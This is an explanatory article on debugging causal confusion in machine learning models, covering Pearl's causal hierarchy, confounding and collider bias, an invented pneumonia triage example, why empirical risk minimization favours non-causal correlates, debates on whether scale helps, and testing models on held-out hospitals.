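# Debugging causal confusion in machine learning models

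## Association, intervention and the question a decision asks

Causal confusion occurs when a machine learning model relies on something that merely accompanies an outcome, but its task calls for something that causes the outcome. A machine learning model is a program, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of recorded examples. For instance, a model trained on the records of past hospital patients can take a new patient's age, diagnoses and test results (the model's features) and output a probability of death. Training favours only a match with the records, so the model may use any feature that improves the match, whether that feature is a cause of death, a sign of some other cause, or a trace of what the hospital did for the patient.

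This is harmless for many purposes. It can cause problems when conditions change, or when a person or a machine acts on the prediction and the action disturbs the pattern that made the prediction accurate. These failures are hard to notice beforehand because the model may do very well on every test that draws on the same records. Debugging them means finding out which features the model relies on, judging whether those features have the right causal relation to the outcome for the intended use, and changing the model where they do not.

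Debugging causal confusion requires a notation for causal claims, because ordinary probability notation cannot express them. Much of the research on causal confusion uses the notation that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from the 1990s on. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares Pearl's graphs with two other main frameworks and stresses that all causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of a purely statistical analysis.

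### Seeing, doing and imagining

*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Questions at the level of association are about how one observation relates to another, for example, what share of pneumonia patients with asthma on their records die. Pearl writes the answer as P(y | x), the probability that the outcome Y has the value y among cases where X has the value x. Anyone with the hospital's records can calculate it.

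Questions at the level of intervention are about what will happen if somebody acts, such as what share of pneumonia patients would die if the hospital admitted none of them to intensive care. This probability is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside rather than observing that value. Researchers can measure it directly with a randomised trial, but generally not from past records, because the patients who went without intensive care were not a random selection.

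Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case that already has an outcome. For example, if a patient stayed on an ordinary ward and died, would she have lived in intensive care? Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows how this differs from an intervention. If doctors give a patient a drug and she does not recover, the probability that she recovered, given the treatment and the observation, is trivially zero. But if a patient did not recover and her treatment is unknown, we can still ask whether she would have recovered with the drug. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she had the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system. The answer has to apply this evidence about the actual case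 to an imagined one in which she had the drug, and no experiment can rerun her illness to check it.

Answers about the same drug can differ between levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Of the resistant people, 95% have hypertension, and nobody else does. Physicians prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

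In the records of this population, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. If a health official took this as a reason to treat everybody, survival would fall to 25%, whereas treating nobody would give 40%. The drug looked so good in the records because physicians had been giving it to the people it helped. The counterfactual result supports their choices, since only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it.

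### Causal graphs and adjustment

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the drug example, arrows run from resistance to hypertension, from hypertension to the drug (because physicians base prescriptions on it), from the drug to survival, and from resistance directly to survival. Resistance is a confounder of the drug and survival, meaning that it is a common cause of both. A confounder makes two variables correlate even when neither causes the other.

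Confounders are common in working medical models. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the primary care data of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model gives a risk of 11%, but it gives 8% if the only change is that she takes no medication. The likely reason is past hypertension, which the model does not include. Past hypertension leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also damages the heart and blood vessels.

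van Geloven and colleagues also discuss a model of death from covid-19, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also contained respiratory disease, which is a mediator (a variable through which a cause has its effect). Smoking causes respiratory disease, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same respiratory health leaves out part of the harm that smoking does. Misreading the result as the effect of smoking nearly led policy-makers in France to leave smokers out of measures to shield people at high risk.

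The smoking comparison may have a second fault. Respiratory disease may be a collider, a variable with two causes, here smoking and some unmeasured genetic weakness. A non-smoker who has respiratory disease is more likely to have the genetic weakness than a smoker who has it, and so may be more likely to die of covid-19. Among people with the disease, smoking and genetic weakness are therefore negatively correlated, although neither affects the other. Adding variables to a model can thus create a misleading association as well as remove one.

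With a graph in hand, do(x) has an exact meaning. Whoever intervenes on X overrides its usual causes, so the graph of the new situation is the old one without the arrows into X. Take the simplest case, in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. The probability of any combination of values is a product of three factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

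The middle factor describes how X ordinarily comes about, for instance how physicians choose whom to treat. An intervention strikes out that factor, puts the chosen value x in its place, and leaves the other two factors alone. Summing what remains over the values of Z gives the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

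P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

The adjustment formula and the ordinary conditional probability differ only in their weights. The formula weights each kind of patient by its share of the whole population, while the conditional probability weights it by its share of the patients who got x.

The drug example shows how much the weights matter. Let Z be hypertension. Among treated patients, all of those with hypertension survive, but only 1.6% of those without it do. Patients with hypertension make up 74% of the people who took the drug, which gives a survival rate of 74%. But they are only 24% of the population, and using that weight gives 25%, the correct figure for treating everybody. Adjusting for hypertension is enough, even though the actual confounder is resistance, because the only roundabout connection between drug and survival passes through hypertension.

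Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a set of variables Z is enough to estimate the effect of X on Y if Z contains nothing that X affects and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Z blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor anything it affects.

All this depends on having the right graph. Pearl points out that with three variables and every arrow drawn, no observation could confirm or refute the assumption that Z is the only common cause of X and Y. The reliability of the result then depends entirely on what the analyst knows about the subject.

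### An invented triage model

Consider a hospital that treats pneumonia, with the following invented figures.

| Pneumonia patients | Share who get intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

The last column follows from the others: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4% for patients with asthma, and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2% for the rest. A model that predicts death from the diagnosis of asthma will correctly output these two risks. Asthma looks protective in these predictions, even though patients with asthma die more often than other patients both when they receive intensive care and when they don't. If the hospital admitted nobody to intensive care, the risks would be 20% for patients with asthma and 12% for the rest.

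A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that does not hold, or does not matter, for the model's intended use, so whether this model has learned one depends on that use. Suppose the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, so that there is no confounder. Then asthma causes lower mortality at this hospital under current practice, because it leads doctors to give more care. If a patient without asthma had it, and the doctors kept behaving as they do, that patient's risk of death would fall from 11.2% to 7.4%.

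Care is the mediator here, and we can separate the part of asthma's effect that passes through it from the rest. If patients with asthma had the same one-in-ten chance of intensive care as everybody else, their risk would be 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.6%. So the disease by itself raises the risk from 11.2% to 18.6%, and the additional care lowers it from 18.6% to 7.4%. The model has no feature for care, so its asthma term combines both effects.

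(The roles change with the question. If one asks instead how far intensive care reduces deaths, asthma becomes a confounder, since it affects both who gets the care and who dies. Let one patient in ten have asthma. Then 5.0% of patients with intensive care die and 12.1% of those without, but the adjustment formula gives 4.2% if everyone got it and 12.8% if no one did. The plain comparison makes intensive care look somewhat less useful than it is.)

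If the hospital now uses the model for triage, it sends patients with low predicted risk home and keeps intensive care for those with high predicted risk. Patients with asthma go home, and their risk of death rises from 7.4% to 20% because they no longer get intensive care. The prediction was accurate until the hospital used it to decide who got that care. It was also the wrong number for ranking patients. An intensive care bed prevents 14 deaths per hundred patients with asthma and 8 per hundred patients without it, so patients with asthma should get priority for scarce beds, but the model ranks them last.

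An insurer could use the same model correctly. The insurer wants to know what share of the pneumonia patients with asthma will die next year if doctors go on treating them as before, and the answer is 7.4%. The 20% figure would be badly wrong for that purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, says that a real pneumonia model with the same pattern is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

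However, the insurer's forecasts are less reliable than they seem. According to van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) in *Prediction meets causal inference*, a risk of this kind carries over to new patients only if about the same proportion get treatment, in every subgroup the model distinguishes, as in the data behind the model. If hospitals adopted the triage rule, the insurer's forecasts would fail along with the hospital's.

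The same work distinguishes several meanings of "a patient's risk", including the risk under existing practice, with whatever treatment patients start later, and the risk if the patient never starts treatment. Only the second kind can guide the decision to start. British doctors use a model called QRISK3 to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers excluded people already on statins but did not account for statins started during the follow-up, so the model estimates risk under existing practice. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that British guidelines recommend considering statins for anyone above 10%. To the extent that statins work, the model's estimate is lower than the patient's risk without them, and a doctor who takes it for the untreated risk will treat too few people.

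Knowing each patient's risk without treatment is not enough to decide who should be treated, because the patients at greatest risk may not be the ones who benefit most. A model's accuracy after deployment also doesn't show that it is helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives all its patients palliative radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the therapy are the ones it helped. They now die sooner, which fits the model's prediction of poor survival. The model's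 AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, therefore stays the same or rises.

Once the pneumonia hospital sent patients with asthma home and admitted the others, its results would reveal the mistake. The death rate would be 20% for patients with asthma and 4% for the others, the reverse of the model's ranking, and the AUC would drop below 0.5, the level expected by chance. At the cancer centre, a routine accuracy check would miss the mistake because the model would still appear to be working.

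### What observed data leave open

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that a better training procedure would not, in general, have detected the care. Training adjusts a model to optimise an objective function, a score computed from the model's outputs and the data. Pearl claims that the choice of score does not affect the level a system can reach. On his account, a system that optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association.

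The pneumonia table shows why, because it could describe either of two hospitals. In the first, intensive care works as described, and without it 20% of patients with asthma would die. In the second, intensive care has no effect, but the doctors are good at recognising lower-risk patients. They admit the 90% of patients with asthma whose risk of death is 6%, and leave out the 10% whose risk is 20%. Among other patients, they admit the 10% whose risk is 4%. Every figure in the two hospitals' records is the same, including who got intensive care. But if both closed their units, the death rate among patients with asthma would rise to 20% in the first and stay at 7.4% in the second.

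Both hospitals have the same records, so any score computed on those records is the same for both, including accuracy, a penalty on complicated models, and performance on data held back from training. None of these scores can be used to tell the right answer about closing the unit from the wrong one. A clinician would dismiss the second hospital as absurd, but would be relying on knowledge that isn't in the table about what intensive care does to a patient with failing lungs.

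Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves that information at one level almost always leaves questions at the higher levels undetermined. "Almost always" means that a system picked at random has probability zero of being one where association fixes the answers to all questions about intervention. Partial knowledge of the mechanism helps, while more data and computing time do not. A causal graph does not specify the size of any effect, but it is often enough to turn a question about intervention into a calculation on records, as it was with the drug and hypertension.

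Data from more hospitals does not necessarily solve the problem, even if biology is the same everywhere and hospital practice varies. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) study this in electronic health records. A laboratory value is in the record only because a clinician ordered the test, so the records mix the patient's physiology with the care process. The researchers prove that agreement between sites does not establish that the underlying biology is the same, and that disagreement does not refute it without further assumptions that cannot be checked from the records. In one worked example, the biology is identical, but outcome rates for apparently similar patients differ by 9.6 percentage points between sites. Some conditions would be enough to solve the problem, but they are demanding. One is having a test that captures exactly the physiology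 relevant to the outcome, with the same assay at every site.

Pearl's claim applies only to data that a system passively receives, a limit that people who cite it sometimes overlook. A program that chooses actions and records the results is gathering information about interventions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) therefore places multi-armed bandits, which learn by repeatedly picking an action and observing the reward, at the second level. Randomised trials supply the same kind of information, and written reports of trials may too, so researchers dispute whether Pearl's claim holds for models trained on large amounts of text. Pearl also exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition, in which interventions play a secondary part, so the claim does not cover the insurer's forecast.

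### Causal confusion and the two questions

The term "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a study of programs that learn a task by copying an expert. In their example, a driving program learns from recordings of a human driver that braking coincides with the dashboard brake light, so it brakes when the light is on. They use "causal misidentification" for cases where such a program fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. They also observe that relying on a correlate that is not a cause does no harm as long as the distribution of situations is the same as in training. It does harm under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. The driving program causes this shift itself as soon as it starts driving.

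The term "causal confusion" also covers models that only make predictions, since they can have the same fault. In this broader sense, a model is causally confused if it relies on a correlate of the outcome where the task requires a cause, and so fails when conditions change or someone acts on its output. Whether a model is confused therefore depends on the task. The pneumonia model is not confused when an insurer uses it, but it is when used for triage. Asthma does affect survival, but a triage decision requires separating the effect of the disease from the effect of care, and the model uses the diagnosis as a proxy for care that the decision may take away.

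Anyone who suspects a model of causal confusion therefore needs to find out both what the model's output depends on and what causes the outcome in the world. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

The question about the output concerns a program. Anyone who can run the program can change one input, hold the rest fixed and see what happens, as often as they like. This is an intervention in Pearl's full sense, but on the model. In PREDICT, switching the medication entry from yes to no lowers the output from 11% to 8%. That finding about PREDICT is exact and certain, but it gives the woman no reason to stop taking her tablets. The effect of stopping on her body is a separate question, which can only be answered with a trial, or with records and a defensible causal graph. Clinicians do seem to confuse the two questions. *Making predictions under interventions*,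 a study of the same New Zealand cohort, describes the practice of editing a patient's inputs to see what a treatment would do, and suggests that it is widespread.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. A model may give no weight to a real cause of the outcome because another feature already carries the same information. An unchanged prediction after an input is edited is therefore not evidence that the feature is harmless to the patient. With the pneumonia model, editing the inputs would show at once that a diagnosis of asthma lowers the predicted risk. To learn that this makes the model unfit for triage, someone would still have to find out that the hospital was sending nine in ten pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and that the care was keeping them alive.

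## Why training favours any correlate that predicts

Ordinary training would not have steered the pneumonia model away from asthma. Developers fit nearly all predictive models by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. The developer picks a loss function ℓ, which turns a prediction and the true outcome into a penalty, such as the square of the difference between them. The training procedure then searches for the model f that minimises

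(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where x_i stands for the features of example i, y_i for its outcome and n for the number of examples.

Minimising squared error with unlimited data and a flexible enough model gives the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the same feature values. Adding a feature to X can never raise the error of this ideal predictor, and it lowers the error whenever the average outcome varies with the new feature among cases that match on all the others. A cause of Y can meet that condition, but so can an effect of Y or a variable that only shares a cause with Y, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

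### A linear example

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a small linear system to show what follows from this. In a version with simpler numbers, X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + e1, where e1 has variance 1

X2 = Y + e2, where e2 has variance 0.25

The terms e1 and e2 are independent random noise with mean zero. For example, Y could be the severity of an infection, X1 the dose of germs the patient took in, and X2 a laboratory reading that rises with severity.

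Both features approximate Y, but X2 does so with a quarter of the noise variance. The best predictor weights each feature in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which gives a ratio of 1 to 4:

Ŷ = 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2

Since X1 = Y − e1 and X2 = Y + e2, the prediction misses Y by 0.2 e1 − 0.8 e2. Its mean squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. A predictor that uses only the cause, Ŷ = X1, has an error of 1. So ERM puts four fifths of the weight on X2, an effect of the outcome, and this is correct if the goal is to minimise mean squared error, because the error is one fifth as large.

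Now suppose we use the model with both features at a hospital with a cruder laboratory test, where e2 has variance 4. Its error becomes 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, while the causal predictor's error is still 1. A smaller change would not have revealed the problem, because this model has the lower error until the variance of e2 passes 1.5, six times its value in training.

Acting on X2 is even worse. If a drug lowers the laboratory reading by 10 without affecting the infection, the predicted severity falls by 8 but the patient is as ill as before.

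More data from the first hospital would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the same weights, 0.2 and 0.8, more precise. Data from other hospitals would help somewhat. If half the training data came from each hospital, the average variance of e2 would be 2.125 and ERM would learn weights of 0.68 and 0.32. The error would then be 0.49 at the first hospital and 0.87 at the second, better than the causal predictor at both. But at a third hospital where e2 had variance 16, the error would be 2.1. The more varied data reduces the model's reliance on X2 but does not remove it, so the model is safe only within roughly the range of conditions it was trained on.

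Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when X1 is the only input, its weight is 1 in every setting, but including X2 makes the weights change between settings. They based a training method on this observation, though according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the method often does no better than ERM.

### Where misleading correlations come from

Effects used as predictors, like X2, are one source of trouble. Another such effect is the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example, which turns on when the driver brakes.

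Confounding is a second source of predictive correlates. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Each predicts the other quite well, but a barrier that flattened the tide would not change the brightness of the night.

The way training cases are selected can produce a correlation that is much weaker, or absent, in other cases. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. The network classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

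In the pneumonia example, the correlation arises because doctors see the feature and treat the patient differently, which changes the outcome in the records.

Collection artefacts come from how the data was gathered. Bell and Wang describe a study by Zech and colleagues (2018) of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. The networks used the token to predict how common the disease was. A related fault, leakage, occurs when a feature exists only because somebody already knows the outcome, such as a billing code for treating the disease that the model is supposed to predict.

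How to repair a model depends partly on whether the correlation it learned exists in the world or only in the sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a task in which a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample would link the background to the label. But if only the waterbird photographs happened to carry a photographer's signature, better sampling would break the link between signature and label.

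### Simplicity bias

The problem described so far affects even the ideal solution. Training on real data adds another, because many different models can fit the same examples equally well. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on background and a rule based on the animal's shape both have zero training error, so ERM does not determine which one the model learns. That depends on the network's design and the search procedure, which tend to produce the rule that is easier to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A background colour that fills half the picture is easier to learn than the outline of an animal that may be standing, lying down or facing away.

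The experiments that Steinmann and colleagues review mostly support this account. Networks trained on the bird photographs often rely on the background even though the bird is in plain view. Networks are also more likely to use a cue when the relevant features are noisier than the cue, as one would expect from the linear example. But in some experiments, networks relied on a cue that was no easier to learn than the relevant features, so simplicity is not the whole explanation.

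Extra capacity can make this problem worse. Suppose 95 of 100 waterbirds in the training set are on water. A rule based on background gets those 95 right, and a large enough network can memorise the other five. No training error then remains to make it learn to use beaks and feet. Steinmann and colleagues report this pattern in overparameterised networks, which have many more adjustable numbers than they need to fit the data.

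### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Shuffling gives both parts the same correlations, so a cue that works in training works equally well in the test. In the linear example, the held-out error would be 0.2 for the predictor that relies on X2 and 1 for the causal one, so a developer who chose between them by held-out error would reject the causal predictor.

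Shuffling also destroys evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain a similar mix of writers. This makes it impossible to see which patterns hold across writers.

Language data have the same weakness. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on popular datasets for this task could often answer correctly from only one of the sentences. The datasets' test sets contained the same giveaway patterns, so a high score was no evidence that a model had compared the sentences.

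Even new test questions can fail to expose a shortcut if they come from the same source. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causation at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words, supplies some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many of the questions about average treatment effects begin by giving the outcome's probability without the treatment and then with it. A solver can nearly always answer these questions about interventions correctly by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This method uses only an association, so the solver doesn't need the graph.

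Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple model that averages many decision trees, on superficial properties of the questions. It scored 87% on average on questions it had not seen, about as well as current language models. It got every question about collider bias right, even though it cannot reason about colliders.

### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises from coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang examined 65 machine learning papers and found that researchers rarely use this definition. The researchers instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it causes social or ethical harm.

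The metal token in the X-rays fails all four criteria, so nobody needs to choose between them in that case. Other correlates meet some criteria and fail others. A correlate that no radiologist has noticed might be a real sign of disease, but requiring models to use what people use would exclude it. A correlation might also hold everywhere and still be an unacceptable basis for a decision such as granting a loan.

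There are good reasons not to define "spurious" in purely causal terms. The night's brightness does not cause the tides, but as Bell and Wang observe, a model could use it to predict them reasonably well, and the moon's effect on both is not about to change. A strict causal test would also rule out most image recognition, because the pixels in a photograph of a cow are effects of the cow and do not make it a cow.

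A correlation can also pass the causal test when it should fail. At the invented hospital, asthma does cause lower mortality because it leads to care, but it is still the wrong thing to use for triage.

Arjovsky and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that we cannot rely on to remain stable. This criterion classifies the tides example correctly. Whether it counts the asthma correlation as spurious depends on what happens later, because that correlation may last for decades as long as nobody uses it to ration intensive care.

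For Steinmann and colleagues, whether a feature is relevant or spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the beak the spurious one. They add that the strength of a correlation doesn't show whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. This criterion comes closest to what debugging needs, provided the description of the task includes the actions that people will take on the output. Its drawback is that no calculation on the data alone can identify the spurious correlations, because someone must first specify what the model is for.

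### Can scale solve the problem?

Much recent progress in AI has come from training bigger networks on larger, more varied datasets. Researchers disagree about whether this also cures causal confusion.

Suppose half the pneumonia patients with asthma in a training set come from hospitals that give nine in ten of them intensive care, and half from hospitals that give it to one in ten. The death rate is 7.4% in the first group and 18.6% in the second. If the records do not show which kind of hospital treated each patient, a model trained with ERM will predict 13% for everyone in both groups, which is wrong for both. A larger network, or one trained on ten times as many records in the same mixture, would also predict 13%.

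A large network may plausibly infer the kind of hospital from other traces in the record, such as the style of the notes, and so recover the two correct rates. That would be a real improvement, but neither rate is the one needed for triage, which is the 20% who would die without intensive care.

#### Learning about experiments from text

Pearl's claim about passively received data has less force for language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, because the text they learn from describes other people's interventions. It includes reports of experiments, textbooks on confounding and many plain statements about what causes what. Most people likewise know that smoking causes cancer because they read or heard it, without running a trial.

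*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this idea directly. The researchers trained an agent only to imitate an expert. In each episode, the expert faced a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. It intervened on every variable in turn to see the effects, then chose the best action for maximising one of the variables. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in new graphs where D was the most important influence on E, or lay on the path from the most important influence to E.

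The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. A language model with 70 billion parameters could also extend a strategy of experimenting to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

This is good evidence that passive training can teach a system how to find causes. It works only if the system can intervene after training, and in further tests Lampinen and colleagues found that observing alone was not enough. A risk model that reads a patient's record and outputs a number cannot intervene.

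#### Theorems about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its environment and makes a decision. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. They prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects the reward.

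The proof infers the causal graph from the agent's decisions under different shifts. Each shift is an intervention on some variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, and the agent is told which shift has occurred. An observer can gradually change the mixture of interventions to find the points where the agent's decision changes. These points determine the whole causal graph and all its probabilities if the agent is optimal, or an approximation if it has a little regret, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

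Both sides of the dispute can use this theorem. If scaling produces a system that is this robust, that system has acquired causal knowledge, however it was trained. But the theorem does not show that scaling will produce one, and Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. The theorem also requires robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment. It does not cover tasks, such as triage, in which the agent's decision affects its reward by changing the environment, though they expect it would extend to such tasks.

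Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that change their environment. They show that anyone who can query an agent able to reach goals of many steps can extract from its choices a model of what each action does. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals, and let the agent succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered estimate of a probability P is then at most

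√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the probability is 0.5, the goals have up to 201 steps, and the agent succeeds half as often as the best agent, this comes to about 0.07. Even a mediocre agent therefore needs an accurate model if its goals are long. But the researchers prove that nothing useful about these probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

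*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, and its regret has to be low only on average over the test goals. The agent need not know anything beyond Pearl's second level, because even perfect performance on these goals does not settle counterfactual questions. Such performance also does not generally settle how variables present at the same moment affect each other. None of these results gives a reason to expect causal knowledge in a model that only has to predict deaths among patients like those in its training data.

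#### Evidence from 2026

Tests show that recent language models are rapidly improving at causal reasoning. *METER* (2026) found that larger models generally do better at causal questions about a given text. Models trained to reason at length before answering also lost less accuracy as the questions moved from finding causes to reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals.

The strongest result comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026). Each task supplies an invented story and a table of data generated from a hidden causal model, and the language model can write and run code to analyse the data. For some questions, the data cannot determine the effect, and the correct response is to decline to answer. On an exam whose make-up follows real datasets, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks marked right or wrong, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5.

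Models scored lower on open-ended questions, at least when the models were slightly older. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models to trace the consequences of premises such as smartphones never having caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. Another language model marked the answers, and half the score depended on how clearly an answer spelled out its causal links, so 64.6 is not the percentage of answers that were correct.

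High scores do not always reflect causal reasoning. Recent models regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, whose questions have no determinate answer without their background conditions and the description of the causal graph. When Clarke and colleagues deleted both, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder were no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer set of questions with very similar design and phrasing. Clarke and colleagues think the models were most likely trained on published CLadder questions and learned their patterns. As evidence, they trained four smaller models on 16,000 CLadder questions. All four models' scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94%, and the smallest model improved about as quickly as the largest.

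Familiar words are another possible shortcut. *Caliper* (2026) points out that a model may answer a question about smoking and cancer from what it has read about them, and that a standard benchmark cannot distinguish this from reasoning about the graph. Leban and colleagues checked for this by swapping the stories and variable names in their tasks, and the results were stable. But their tasks, like CLadder's, come from a generator, so the deletion test that Clarke and colleagues applied to CLadder would be a useful further check.

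The results for GPT-6 Astra are strong evidence that systems trained largely on text can learn to reason about causes. They do not show that such systems will rely on causes when their training rewards something else. A language model might correctly explain why asthma looks protective in hospital records. But if it were then trained on those records to predict deaths, ERM would still push its predictions towards 7.4% for patients with asthma and 11.2% for everyone else, because those predictions have the lowest error.

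## Test the model in new settings and on edited inputs

A model trained on those records would pass any test using other records from the same hospitals. To expose the fault, a tester needs cases in which the suspected cue and the outcome no longer go together. Another hospital's records may contain such cases, the existing records may already contain a few, and the tester can make more by editing inputs. These tests require only the model's outputs, so a tester can also run them on a commercial product whose workings are secret.

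### Hold out whole sites and periods

The first step is to train the model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital, instead of testing on a random sample of cases. Holding out the most recent year of data shows whether the model still works when equipment or practice changes, but cues specific to one hospital will usually be in both the training and test data.

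*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested networks this way on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

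Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without, there is a roughly 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network can rank all such pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. Developers who pool data from several sites should therefore report the AUC for each site.

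Zech and colleagues confirmed this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a stronger cue for pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

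Many of the covid-19 detectors of 2020 were trained on data with an even stronger cue. Their developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

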